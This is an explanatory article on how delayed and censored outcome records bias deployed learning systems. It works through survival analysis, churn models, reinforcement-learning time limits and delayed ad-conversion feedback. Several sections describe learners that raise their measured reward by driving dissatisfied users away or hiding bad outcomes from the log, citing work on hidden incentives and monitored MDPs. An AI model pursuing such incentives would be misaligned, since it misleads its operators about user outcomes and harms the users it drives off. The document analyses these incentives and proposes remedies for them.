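# How Delayed and Censored Outcome Signals Shape What Deployed Learners Optimize

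## How deployed systems learn from outcomes, and which outcomes go missing

A deployed learner is a machine-learning system that its operator keeps training on records of how people use it. Recommender systems, advertising systems, voice assistants and chatbots can all work this way. The most important of these records are outcome signals. An outcome signal is any record of how things turned out for a user, such as a purchase, a rating, a return visit or an accepted edit, that the operator uses to train the system or to choose between versions of it. These records are almost never complete. Training on them makes a system good at producing the outcomes that are recorded, which can differ systematically from the outcomes that users had.

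### The learning loop

A deployed system serves users, for example by ranking videos or answering questions. Software logs what the system did and what the users did next, then turns the log into labels (the right answers for past cases) or rewards (scores for past actions). The operator uses these to retrain the model or to choose between two versions. The resulting model then serves users, and the cycle repeats.

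*Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a loop of this kind at ByteDance, TikTok's developer. One queue collects user actions such as clicks and likes, and another collects features, the facts about the user and the item that the model uses as input. A program called a joiner matches actions to features by a key unique to each request and writes out a training example. Training machines process the examples as they arrive and send updated parameters to the serving machines at intervals of minutes.

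Systems in such loops learn and choose mainly by three methods. Supervised learning fits a model to examples by making its average error on them small. Each example pairs an input with a known answer, such as the facts about a shopper with whether the shopper bought. *Performative Prediction* (2020) starts from the textbook setting, in which the examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution, so the model's predictions don't influence the data.

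Reinforcement learning trains a system to favour actions that lead to a high cumulative reward. At each step the system acts, its environment moves to a new state, and a numerical reward follows. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) points out that the traditional formulation assumes the learner always observes the reward.

An A/B test randomly assigns users to two versions of a product and compares the results. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, so a later difference between them reflects the versions. The operator usually keeps the version that performs better, so the test is part of the learning loop even if nobody retrains a model.

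### Four ways an outcome goes missing

Between the system's action and the training example, an outcome can drop out in four ways.

- It is late: a shopper buys an item days after seeing it, when the model has already trained on that day's log.
- The record ends too soon: an analyst closes the data in June, and a customer who joined in May has not yet cancelled.
- The user has left: a non-native speaker gives up on a voice assistant that keeps mishearing them, and it receives no more of their speech.
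- Someone discards the record: an engineer deletes most of the examples in which the user did not click, to keep them from swamping the rest.

Feedback delay is the time between an action and the recording of its outcome. A system can capture late outcomes by waiting for them. At ByteDance, Liu and colleagues store on disk the features of requests that are still waiting for an outcome, because memory could not hold them all. The system can then match a purchase to its request even days later, but by that time a model that updates every few minutes has changed many times without learning from the purchase.

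The customer who has not yet cancelled in June is a case of right censoring, in which observation stops before the event happens and shows only that it had not happened by then. *Pitfalls and perils of survival analysis under incorrect assumptions* separates administrative censoring, where the follow-up period ends, from cases where a participant withdraws or drops out of contact. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event, has standard tools for such records, including the Kaplan–Meier curve. As *Survival Analysis Part I* explains, these tools assume that people lost at a given moment are as likely to have the event later as people who remain. That assumption usually holds when follow-up ends on a fixed date, but often fails when people leave early.

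Churn is a user's departure from a service, and attrition is the loss of users from a record or a study. Medical studies lose patients too. According to *Loss to Clinic and Five-Year Mortality among HIV-Infected Antiretroviral Therapy Initiators*, HIV studies often censor a patient after an absence from the clinic of between 3 and 18 months, then assume that the patient's hazard equals that of comparable patients who still attend. (The hazard is the chance that an event happens in the next period, given that it has not happened yet.) If the absent patients are getting no care anywhere, they may be dying at a higher rate, and the study will understate mortality. This is called informative censoring because the chance of being censored depends on the outcome. The observed cases are then not a fair sample, even after adjustment for what is known about them. *Survival Analysis Part IV* warns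 that informative censoring is hard to detect and assess. An analyst who ignores it and uses only the people who remain to judge results for everyone served commits survivorship bias.

Deletion is the easiest kind of data loss to correct for, if the deletion rule was recorded. Liu and colleagues discard many examples without a positive response, which tends to make the model overpredict positive responses. Because they know what they removed, they can correct the predictions during serving. If nobody kept a count of the deleted records, a later analyst cannot tell how many outcomes are missing.

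A lender who turns down an applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) uses this as an example of data that exist only when the decision is positive. This related case differs from a lost outcome because no repayment or default took place.

### Missing at random and not at random

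Whether an analyst can correct for missing outcomes depends on why they are missing. *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (2013) traces the central term to a 1976 paper by the statistician Donald Rubin. Data are missing completely at random if the chance that a value is missing has nothing to do with any of the data. They are missing at random, a confusing name, if that chance may depend on what the analyst has observed but, given that, does not depend on the missing values:

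P(pattern of missing values | all data) = P(pattern of missing values | observed data)

Suppose young users rate an app less often than old ones. If the log records everyone's age, and satisfied and dissatisfied users of the same age are equally likely to rate, the ratings are missing at random, and giving more weight to the young users who did rate corrects the average. If dissatisfied users are less likely to rate than satisfied users of the same age, the ratings are missing not at random, and weighting by age still leaves an error in the average.

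The observed data alone cannot show which situation holds. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018) calls Rubin's condition untestable. In *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random* (2026), Mathur, Zhang and colleagues want investigators to justify the condition by naming the causal mechanisms that make values go missing. Adjusting for every available variable is no substitute for that justification. In their analysis of a Stockholm health survey, income should be left out of the adjustment, and including it pulled the estimated effects towards zero.

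An operator can collect a random sample of outcomes. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) describes such a sample, collected in 2006 from users of Yahoo's LaunchCast internet radio. Each participant rated ten songs drawn at random from a set of 1,000, and the researchers compared these ratings with those that 5,400 of the participants had earlier given to songs they chose themselves. Four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer in the random sample. About 65% of users said their opinion of a song affects whether they rate it. Some 94% said they rate songs they love "very often", against 78% for songs they hate and 37% for songs they feel neutral about. The station also played more of what users had rated highly, which affected the opinions it could collect. Marlin and colleagues concede that the gap between the two sets of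 ratings is not conclusive by itself, since the data could still be missing at random under a richer model. Together with the survey answers, the gap is strong evidence that the ratings were not missing at random.

Demographic weighting would not necessarily have helped. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse Bias* (2013) reports an analysis of American surveys in which volunteers were more likely to respond than non-volunteers. The difference persisted within demographic groups, so the usual corrections could not remove it. Falling response rates had probably made volunteers look increasingly common.

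### The size of the error

A short formula gives the error in an average when some outcomes are missing:

observed average − true average = Cov(reward, chance of observation) / average chance of observation

The covariance, Cov, is positive if users with high rewards are more likely to leave a record and negative if they are less likely to. Meng (2018) derives the identity in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*. Let G be a user's reward, and let R be 1 if the log contains it and 0 if it does not. The observed average is E(RG)/E(R), where E means the average over all users. Subtracting the true average, E(G), gives [E(RG) − E(R)E(G)]/E(R), and the expression in square brackets is the covariance of R and G. The identity is exact and assumes only that the records are trustworthy. If R is replaced by each user's chance of being observed, the identity holds approximately for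 the expected observed average, as Bethlehem shows for surveys in *Working with Response Probabilities*.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 users, half are satisfied (reward 1) and leave a record 80% of the time, while half are dissatisfied (reward 0) and leave one 20% of the time. The log then contains 400 satisfied users and 100 dissatisfied ones. The observed average reward is 0.8, but the true average is 0.5. In the formula, E(RG) is 0.4 and E(R)E(G) is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the covariance is 0.15. Dividing by the average chance of observation, 0.5, gives an error of 0.3.

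If every user left a record half the time, the log would be just as short, but the expected error would be zero. Bethlehem's general point is that a low response rate biases an estimate only when responding is linked to the thing being measured. A longer log doesn't remove this bias. With ten million users and the same two rates, the observed average is still 0.8. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) describes a real example, a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week. By May 2021 the survey overstated first-dose COVID-19 vaccination among American adults by 17 percentage points, and in April its estimate was no more accurate than that of a simple random sample of ten people.

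In practice, the covariance is hard to estimate because of the nonresponse itself, as Flygare and Hedlin note in *Empirical Study on the Size of Nonresponse Bias*. In the example, an operator who knows only that 1,000 users produced 400 good outcomes and 100 bad ones can place the true average between 0.4 (if all the missing users were dissatisfied) and 0.9 (if all were satisfied). Narrowing that range requires outside information or an assumption.

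### A biased estimate and an incentive

The gaps in the log make the observed average wrong, but they don't necessarily lead an operator to choose the wrong version. An operator comparing versions will still pick the best one as long as the rates stay at 80% and 20%, because the observed average then rises with the share of satisfied users. This no longer holds if the versions differ in whose outcomes go missing.

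Suppose the operator tries two replacements for the current version. Version A serves people better. Version B serves them worse and is so irritating that most dissatisfied users quit before reaching the rating screen. Under all three versions, satisfied users leave a record 80% of the time.

| Version | Satisfied users per 1,000 | Dissatisfied users who leave a record | Observed average | True average |
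|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 500 | 20% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| A | 600 | 20% | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| B | 400 | 5% | 0.91 | 0.40 |

An operator who chooses by the observed average adopts B, the version that satisfies the fewest people. Missing outcomes bias an estimate. If the system's own actions affect which outcomes go missing, the missing outcomes also reward the system for making bad outcomes go unobserved, even if no one intends it.

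The reward depends on how the operator scores missing outcomes. Counting each one as zero gives the three versions scores of 0.40, 0.48 and 0.32, which ranks them correctly, but a version could then raise its score by prompting its satisfied users for more ratings. A stricter remedy is to define the goal over all rewards, recorded or not. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) does this for reinforcement learning. A separate process, the monitor, governs what the learner observes, while the goal includes the environment's reward even when the learner doesn't observe it. By definition, the learner then gains nothing by hiding a bad outcome. It still has to estimate the rewards it cannot observe, and the problem is hopeless if rewards are never observable.

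Predictive models face a version of the same incentive. *Performative Power* (2022) splits the error of a newly deployed model into its error on the data that the current model produces and the change in error caused by the new model's effect on people. A model can reduce the first part by learning and the second by steering, for instance by moving a population towards behaviour that is easier to predict. Dean, Dong and colleagues argue in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (2024) that designers in supervised and reinforcement learning tend to neglect such effects. In recommender systems, these effects include people's decisions about whether to take part.

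An incentive can exist without a system acting on it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks. If some users are easier to predict than others, driving away the harder ones would raise the score. When the training method ignores the system's effect on its future audience, this incentive stays "hidden" and the system behaves as if it were absent, but other methods reveal the incentive, and the system may then act on it.

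In the simplest experiment by Krueger and colleagues, a model predicts two random numbers that each average zero. The best prediction is zero for both unless the model exploits a loophole they added, in which predicting more than 0.5 for one number makes the other less variable at the next step, and easier to predict. Models trained the ordinary way did not exploit it. When the researchers added population-based training, which runs several learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best, the learners often did, although the measure of performance had not changed. An operator who runs several versions for weeks and keeps the top scorer is doing something similar by hand.

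The same training method produced faster and larger shifts in users' interests in a simulated recommender. Krueger and colleagues had built the possibility of such shifts into the simulation, so the result shows that changing the training method can bring out this behaviour, but it is little evidence of how common the behaviour is in real products. They also tried a remedy, moving learners between separate copies of the environment so that none could benefit later from the changes it had caused. This worked in the simple tests but failed in the simulated recommender.

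## One set of user records under survival analysis, churn models and reinforcement learning

An operator whose log is missing some outcomes has to handle them somehow, even if only by recording a zero or deleting the row. Survival analysis, churn models and reinforcement learning handle them differently and for different purposes. Survival analysis and churn models forecast when users will leave, while a reinforcement learner chooses how to treat users and so changes who leaves.

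Suppose the operator of a monthly subscription service pulls the records of six customers on a single day. Ana left after month 1, Ben after month 2 and Dev after month 4. Cleo, who joined two months ago, and Eve and Finn, who joined five months ago, are still active. The operator wants to know what share of customers stay past month 4.

### Survival analysis

The survival function, S(t), is the probability that a customer is still active after t months. To last that long, a customer has to get through each month in turn. If h(t) is the hazard of leaving in month t, then

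S(t) = [1 − h(1)] × [1 − h(2)] × … × [1 − h(t)]

The event need not be a departure: advertisers use survival models for the delay between a click and a purchase.

The operator can't find S(4) by counting, because Cleo's fourth month has not happened yet. The hazards are easier to estimate because a hazard concerns only people who are still present and under observation, as Beyersmann, Schmoor and Schumacher (2025) explain in *Hazards Constitute Key Quantities for Analyzing, Interpreting and Understanding Time‐to‐Event Data*. Each customer counts towards the months the operator has on record and drops out of the calculation afterwards. The Kaplan–Meier method estimates each month's hazard by dividing departures by the number of customers under observation, then multiplies the monthly chances of staying to estimate S(4).

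| Month | Customers under observation | Departures | Estimated hazard | Estimated share still active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 1/6 | 83% |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 1/5 | 67% |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 67% |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 1/3 | 44% |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 44% |

Cleo counts in months 1 and 2, which she completed, but not in month 3. The estimated probability of staying past month 4 is 5/6 × 4/5 × 2/3, or about 44%.

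Simpler methods give different answers. Dropping the three active customers gives 0%, because none of the others stayed past month 4. Treating everyone's last day on record as a departure gives 33% (Eve and Finn out of six), and assuming that Cleo will stay gives 50%. The Kaplan–Meier estimate is (2 + 2/3)/6 = 44%. It falls between 33% and 50% because it in effect gives Cleo a two-thirds chance of getting through month 4, the share of Dev, Eve and Finn who did.

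Six customers are too few for a dependable estimate, but the shortcuts would still give wrong answers with a larger sample. In *The effect of ignoring censoring in survival analysis*, Bouaziz simulated event times with a true average of 5. When observation stopped too early in half the cases, dropping those cases gave an average of about 2.8, and counting the end of observation as the event gave about 3.6. When it stopped too early in a tenth of cases, both shortcuts still gave about 4.7. Increasing the sample size did not reduce the errors. Kaplan–Meier estimates are also poor at long durations, where few people remain under observation, so Bouaziz also compared the methods on the average time up to a limit of 6. With half the cases cut short, the Kaplan–Meier error was about 0.001, compared with 0.7 and 1.4 for the shortcuts.

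The gap is equally clear in the real leukaemia trial that Bouaziz uses as a teaching example. Of 21 treated patients, 12 had no recorded relapse. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of the share still in remission after ten weeks is 75%. Using only the nine patients with a recorded relapse would have lowered the estimate to 44%.

### Censoring weights

Inverse-probability-of-censoring weighting reaches the same 44% for the six customers by a different route. The analyst sets aside the customers whose outcome is unknown and makes the others count for more. Prince, Bommert and colleagues (2025), in *On the estimation of inverse-probability-of-censoring weights*, define the weights using G(t), the probability that observation of a person continues past time t. To estimate who is still active after month t, the analyst gives each customer one of these weights:

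- 1/G(just before departure), if the customer left by month t
- 1/G(t), if the customer was still active after month t
- 0, if observation stopped before either was known

In the example, G drops only once before month 5. Four customers remained after Ben left in month 2, and then observation of Cleo stopped, so G falls from 1 to 3/4. Ana and Ben get a weight of 1 each, Cleo gets 0, and Dev, Eve and Finn get 4/3 each. The weights add up to 6. Eve's and Finn's add up to 8/3, which is again 44% of the total. The two results agree because the Kaplan–Meier estimate is a special case of these weights, as *A comparison of Kaplan–Meier-based inverse probability of censoring weighted regression methods* (2024) notes.

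The weights are more useful when some customers are more likely than others to drop out of the record. If phone users disappear from the log more often than desktop users, the analyst can estimate G separately for each group and give the remaining phone users larger weights. According to Prince and colleagues, the correction works only if the analyst has the right model of censoring. Large weights also make the estimate less precise. If a certain kind of user has a 1% chance of remaining in the log, each one who remains counts as a hundred users, so a handful of people can determine the result.

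Both methods assume that censoring is uninformative, at least among users who match on everything the analyst adjusts for. That is reasonable for Cleo, whose record ends only because the operator ran the report that day. If she had blocked the service's tracking because it annoyed her, a two-thirds chance of staying would be too high. Adjusting for more characteristics can make the assumption more plausible, but like Rubin's condition it can't be tested, as *Calibration of cause-specific absolute risk for external validation* points out.

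An estimate can remain sound even when the end of the record depends on when customers leave. Beyersmann and colleagues discuss clinical trials that close once a planned number of patients have had the event. A subscription service could likewise end its record after the thousandth cancellation. The estimate would remain sound because learning that other people have cancelled doesn't change any one customer's hazard.

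A company's own software can also cause censoring. Xu, Zhang and Miller (2025), in *Frailty-Aware Transformer for Recurrent Survival Modeling of Driver Retention in Ride-Hailing Platforms*, study how long drivers in Toronto wait without a passenger before they log off. If a trip interrupts the wait, the record is censored at that moment, because nobody learns when the driver would have logged off. Earlier research that Xu and colleagues review found that drivers log off strategically outside busy areas. Drivers there presumably also get fewer trips, so the long waits on record would come disproportionately from quiet areas. An analysis that ignored location would then overstate how readily drivers in general log off.

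### Churn models with a fixed window

Many companies treat churn as a yes-or-no prediction. An analyst picks a date, collects what the company knew about each customer by then, and labels each one by whether they left within the next 30 days. Any standard classifier can learn from these labels. The company then scores its current customers and might send a discount to those with the highest predicted risk.

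A churn label requires a complete observation window. Suppose the operator asks which of the five customers who were active after month 1 left within the following three months. Ben and Dev left, Eve and Finn stayed, and Cleo has no label because only one of her three months is on record. Counting Cleo as having stayed gives a churn rate of 40%, and excluding her gives 50%. The Kaplan–Meier estimate for the same three months is 47%.

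A one-month window removes the problem. The six customers have 19 months on record between them, and the operator knows whether the customer left at the end of each month, which happened three times. A classifier that predicts departure in the next month from how long a customer has been subscribed is estimating the hazard, and multiplying the monthly chances of staying would reproduce the Kaplan–Meier curve. But each prediction covers only the next month.

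Labels with no fixed window are worse. *Lecture 21*, from a 2025–26 University of British Columbia course, uses a telecom company's records, in which 1,370 of 5,282 customers had left by the collection date. A classifier trained on "has left by now" treats a customer who joined last month the same as one who has stayed for years. An analyst who studies only the customers who left will underestimate how long customers stay, because those customers had stayed 17.9 months on average, while current subscribers had already stayed 37.8 months. On the Kaplan–Meier curve, about 80% of customers are still subscribed after 20 months.

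Services without a cancel button also have no record of when users leave, so departures have to be inferred from inactivity. In *Effects of Mainstream Visibility on Conspiracy Communities*, Attanasio, Corso and colleagues (2026) counted users of a Reddit forum as gone if they had been silent for at least the last 30 days of the study year. A 15-day rule gave nearly identical results, but with a 60-day rule the retention curves of two of the four groups overlapped. Some silent users also come back. In *Understanding Long-Term Dynamics of Individual Metro Usage*, Wang, Urbano and colleagues (2026) used four years of fare-card records from the Shanghai metro and found that an inactive passenger's chance of returning fell sharply with time away. A short silence is therefore much weaker evidence of departure than a long one, and a rule with a single cut-off will label some pauses as churn.

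### The shifted-beta-geometric model

A classifier that uses changing facts about customers, such as their recent calls to customer service, can be good at identifying who is about to leave. It is little help in forecasting how many will remain in five years, because their future calls are unknown. Fader and Hardie (2007), in *How to Project Customer Retention*, offer a model for longer forecasts that uses no customer characteristics.

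In their shifted-beta-geometric model, each customer in effect tosses a coin at the end of every contract period and leaves if it comes up heads. The chance of heads, θ, stays the same for a given customer but differs between customers. The model describes the spread of θ with a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. Averaging over customers gives a simple formula for retention in period t, the share of customers active at the start of the period who are still active at the end:

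retention in period t = (β + t − 1)/(α + β + t − 1)

Retention rises with t whatever the values of α and β, even though no customer's θ ever changes.

Fader and Hardie tested the model on two groups of subscribers whom a company had followed for 12 years. They fitted α and β to the first seven years and forecast the rest. A customer who left in year 3 was counted using the probability of leaving in year 3, and one still active after year 7 using the probability of lasting at least seven years. The fit therefore uses exactly what the company knows about censored customers, as survival analysis does. For the company's "Regular" customers, the fitted values were α = 0.704 and β = 1.182, which imply retention of 63% in year 1 and 95% in year 12. Actual retention matched both figures to the nearest percentage point. The forecast number of customers surviving to year 12 was 2% too high for this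 group and 4% too high for the "High End" group. For the High End group, a straight line fitted to the same seven years gave a forecast 81% too low, and a quadratic curve gave one 92% too high.

In *“How to Project Customer Retention” Revisited*, Fader, Hardie and colleagues (2018) fitted the model to only the first five years of records, and it did less well. The values for Regular customers barely moved, but those for the High End group roughly doubled, which suggests that assuming a constant chance of leaving for each customer did not describe that group well. An extended model lets each customer's chance of leaving drift over time. Fader and colleagues found that when individual chances do change, they are more likely to rise with tenure than to fall, contrary to companies' common assumption that customers grow more loyal the longer they stay.

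### Rising retention without rising loyalty

The increase in retention comes from sorting, which is easier to see with only two kinds of customer. Suppose 1,000 people join on the same day. Half of them stay each month with probability 0.9 and rate the service 5 out of 5. The other half stay with probability 0.5 and rate it 2. Nobody's opinion or chance of staying ever changes. The expected numbers are:

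| End of month | Customers who rate it 5 | Customers who rate it 2 | Retention during the month | Average rating of those left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 500 | 500 | – | 3.50 |
| 1 | 450 | 250 | 70.0% | 3.93 |
| 2 | 405 | 125 | 75.7% | 4.29 |
| 3 | 364.5 | 62.5 | 80.6% | 4.56 |

The average rating rises because most of the dissatisfied customers have left. The 427 people who remain after month 3 would also have given an average rating of 4.56 on their first day. An operator who saw only the last two columns might conclude that the service was getting better, but comparing each person's rating with the same person's earlier rating would show no improvement.

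*Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) collects many examples of this effect. The rate at which released prisoners reoffend falls with time since release, which may mean that individuals settle down. The decline could also come from two groups with different but constant hazards, because members of the high-hazard group drop out of the count sooner. Any trait correlated with the hazard can mislead in the same way. If fat fish die sooner than lean ones, the average weight of a population can stay level between ages three and four while every surviving fish gains weight.

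Retention figures alone can't distinguish sorting from growing loyalty. A thousand identical customers whose chance of staying rose from 70% to 75.7% to 80.6% would produce the same retention column. The distinction matters to an operator considering a discount for the first three months. If loyalty grows with tenure, the discount may pay for itself later. If the whole rise is sorting, dissatisfied customers will be as likely to leave when the discount ends as on the day they joined.

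### Reinforcement learning and the value of a user

A reinforcement learner works with rewards, which might be revenue, ratings or return visits, as when a video app trains its recommender to bring users back sooner. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard definition of the cumulative reward that the learner tries to maximise:

cumulative reward = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

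R₁ is the next reward, R₂ is the one after that, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, each step of delay reduces a reward's value by a tenth. Discounting keeps the sum finite when the rewards could go on forever.

A constant chance of departure has the same effect. Suppose a customer brings in one unit in the first month and one in every later month that they stay, and stays each month with probability s. The chance of reaching the second month is s, the chance of reaching the third is s², and so on. The expected total is

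1 + s + s² + … = 1/(1 − s)

which is 10 units for s = 0.9 and 2 for s = 0.5. A learner that believed customers never leave, but discounted future rewards with γ = s, would arrive at the same totals. If a learner discounts and customers also leave, the two factors multiply. The usual formula for the lifetime value of a customer, which Fader and Hardie also use, combines them in this way: it weights each period's profit by the chance that the customer is still there and by a financial discount.

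Departure works as a discount factor only when all customers have the same constant chance of leaving. The 1,000 customers in the sorting example are worth 6 units each on average, halfway between 10 for the loyal customers and 2 for the others. An operator who applied the first month's 70% retention forever would get 1/(1 − 0.7), or 3.3 units, because that calculation ignores the loyal customers who remain after the others have gone.

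Once the learner's actions can affect s, keeping a customer becomes part of what it optimizes. Permanently raising s from 0.5 to 0.55 adds only about 0.2 units to a customer's value, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 adds 10. If both improvements cost the same, a learner that maximizes total reward will concentrate on customers who were already likely to stay.

### When the log stops before the user leaves

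Suppose the service can show its customers a little advertising or a lot. Light advertising earns 1 unit a month per customer, and each customer stays for another month with probability 0.9. Heavy advertising earns 3 units a month but lowers that probability to 0.5. Over a customer's whole stay, light advertising earns an average of 10 units and heavy advertising earns 6.

A learner trained on a six-month log may make the opposite choice. The expected rewards within six months are 4.7 units for light advertising and 5.9 for heavy. If the software treats the end of the log as the customer's departure, the learner will choose heavy advertising. Light advertising has the higher expected reward only when the log covers at least nine months.

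Pardo and colleagues call this treatment of time limits a common mistake and give a rule that avoids it. Many reinforcement learners keep an estimate, V, of the cumulative reward they can expect from each state onwards. After each step, the learner moves its estimate for the previous state towards a target:

- target = R, if the environment itself ended the interaction
- target = R + γV(next state), otherwise, including when a time limit stopped it

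A cancelled subscription belongs in the first line, because no further reward will follow. The end of a log belongs in the second, because the customer is still subscribed and will probably go on producing rewards. The learner fills in this unobserved future with its own estimate, which is called bootstrapping.

The rule changes the estimated value of the six subscribers by a factor of two. Suppose each month on record brings in one unit, with no discounting, and V is the same for every active subscriber. Three of the 19 months ended in a departure and 16 did not, so V = 1 + (16/19)V, which gives 6.3 units. If the software also records Cleo, Eve and Finn as departures, then V = 1 + (13/19)V, which gives 3.2 units.

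Much like the Kaplan–Meier estimate, bootstrapping assigns Cleo the future of comparable customers, so it depends on a similar assumption. If records tend to stop when customers are fed up, V will be too high. Bootstrapping also needs good estimates for the states in which logs end. Pardo and colleagues recommend starting training from widely varied states, so that the learner encounters situations it could not otherwise reach within the time limit. A new service cannot do this, because nobody has yet been a customer for five years.

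One of their experiments used a small grid with a reward of 50 in one corner and 20 in the opposite corner. Each move cost 1, and training episodes stopped after three steps. A learner that treated the time limit as a real ending always headed for the nearer reward. A learner that used bootstrapping headed for the larger one, even from squares too far away to reach it in three steps. In a harder test, a simulated one-legged robot trained this way in episodes of only 200 steps learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps. The gain is often smaller. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), simulated robots could learn to walk without bootstrapping, but total reward was about 10% to 20% higher with it.

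The mistake lowers some estimates more than others. Pardo and colleagues observed that in some tasks, learners ran into the time limit more often as they improved, because they no longer fell over before reaching it. In a subscription log, the customers still subscribed when the record ends are disproportionately those the service has treated well. Marking them as departures lowers the estimated value of the actions that kept them.

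When the time limit is part of the task, Pardo and colleagues advise giving the learner the remaining time as an input. Their hopping robot, scored on the distance it covered within a fixed period, learned to throw itself forward just before the end. Falling didn't lower its score, because it could earn no reward after the period ended. An advertising system scored only on a customer's first 30 days has a similar incentive to use up the customer's patience on day 30.

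If a service has no cancel button, its operator has to decide whether to treat a user's silence as a departure or as a cut-off in the record. Treating it as a cut-off makes the learner predict future rewards from people who have left for good, while treating it as a departure makes the learner undervalue people who are only taking a break.

### Forecasting departures and causing them

A churn model predicts a customer's departure without causing it. The company may act on the forecast, but the model is trained for accuracy, and the company can't tell from a high risk score whether a discount would change the customer's mind. A reinforcement learner has to learn the effects of its actions because its training target includes them. Whether it acts to keep a dissatisfied user depends on how the operator scores that user's presence and absence.

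In the sorting example, suppose each customer's rating is also the learner's monthly reward. A customer who rates the service 2 and stays each month with probability 0.5 contributes an expected 2 × 2 = 4 units, so keeping them increases the learner's total reward. Suppose the operator then subtracts the starting average of 3.5 from every rating, so that good months count as positive and bad ones as negative. The same customer now contributes −1.5 a month, or −3 in total. Since a departed customer contributes zero, the learner would gain 1.5 units by making that customer leave after the first month. If the reward is instead the average rating of the remaining customers, driving out all 500 dissatisfied people raises it from 3.5 to 5.

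Subtracting a constant from every reward would not change the best policy if the interaction went on forever, but it matters here because the learner can affect how long the interaction lasts. The same shift in the ratings would not change a Kaplan–Meier curve or a shifted-beta-geometric forecast, since both use only the dates on which people left or were last seen.

| Approach | What it predicts | How it treats missing outcomes | Does it choose actions? | Where it fails |
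|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival analysis (Kaplan–Meier, censoring weights) | The share of users still active after a given time | Counts users for as long as they were under observation, or gives extra weight to comparable users who remained | No | When users drop out of the record because they are unusually likely to leave |
| Fixed-window churn model | Whether a user will leave within, say, 30 days | Has no label for a user until the window is complete | No, though companies use its scores to target offers | Beyond the window, and where nobody records departures |
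| Shifted-beta-geometric churn model | Retention in future periods | Uses the probability that a user lasts at least as long as observed | No | When individual users' chances of leaving change over time |
| Reinforcement learning | The cumulative reward that follows from an action | Adds an estimate of future reward at a cut-off, and zero after a departure | Yes, and so it affects who leaves | When software records cut-offs as departures, or when the reward makes some users worth more gone than present |

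## Advertising systems that learn before the purchase has happened

Many online advertisers pay only when a user takes an action they want, such as buying something after clicking an ad. The advertising platform therefore predicts how likely each ad is to lead to a purchase and uses that prediction to bid for advertising space, so an ad with a low predicted purchase rate wins less space. The platform trains its prediction model on past clicks, but some of the people who clicked most recently will buy later and have not done so yet.

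### Fresh labels and finished labels

A click log has a field for the time of purchase, which stays empty until a purchase happens. A standard classifier needs a yes or a no for every click, and the simplest rule counts an empty field as a no. This rule treats right-censored clicks, whose final outcome is not yet known, as failures. Some of these labels are false negatives because a purchase follows later.

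The platform could wait before labelling each click, but buyers can take weeks to purchase. In *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback*, Yasui, Morishita and colleagues (2020) examined a public log from the advertising company Criteo. About 30% of purchases came within an hour of the click, half came after more than a day, and 13% came after more than two weeks. A platform that waited two weeks would still mislabel about one buyer in eight as a non-buyer, and its model would have learned nothing from the last two weeks of clicks. Products, seasons and campaigns change in the meantime, and Yasui and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 11.3% of traffic came from new campaigns.

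### A preference for fast buyers

Suppose that two ads each lead to a purchase after 10% of clicks. Delays follow an exponential distribution, in which a buyer who has not yet bought is equally likely to buy on any given day. The average delay is one day for the first ad and five days for the second. The share of buyers who have bought within t days is 1 − exp(−t/average delay), so the purchase rate in the log depends on how long the platform waits before labelling a click:

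| Wait before labelling | Fast ad | Slow ad |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 6.3% | 1.8% |
| 3 days | 9.5% | 4.5% |
| 7 days | 10.0% | 7.5% |
| 14 days | 10.0% | 9.4% |

A model trained on one-day-old labels predicts a purchase rate of 6.3% for the fast ad and 1.8% for the slow one. If each advertiser pays $50 per purchase, a click on either ad is worth $5 to the platform, but the model's predictions imply values of $3.16 and $0.91. The slow ad would need a true purchase rate of about 35% to get the same prediction as the fast ad. The system therefore favours people who buy within a day, although the platform set out to find buyers in general.

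Favoring quick purchases is sometimes reasonable. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction* that users of the shopping app Taobao with high purchase rates also bought sooner. In such cases, ranking by early purchases will often put the better prospects first, but it works poorly for products that people take time to choose, such as sofas.

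The early purchase rate is the product of two unknowns:

early purchase rate = eventual purchase rate × share of buyers who have bought by then

Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) point out in *TWICE* that a platform can't tell from early labels alone whether an ad has few buyers or slow ones. It also needs information about the delays.

### Chapelle's delayed feedback model

Olivier Chapelle's *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014) adds a second model that predicts the delay. Let p be the probability that a click ever leads to a purchase, and let λ be the rate at which eventual buyers buy, so that the average delay is 1/λ. In survival analysis terms, λ is a constant hazard. Both p and λ depend on features of the user and the ad.

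If a purchase came d days after the click, the user had to be a buyer, which has probability p, and had to take d days, which has probability density λ exp(−λd). The likelihood of this record is

p × λ exp(−λd)

If t days have passed without a purchase, either the user will never buy, or the user will buy but needs more than t days. The likelihood is the sum of the two probabilities:

(1 − p) + p × exp(−λt)

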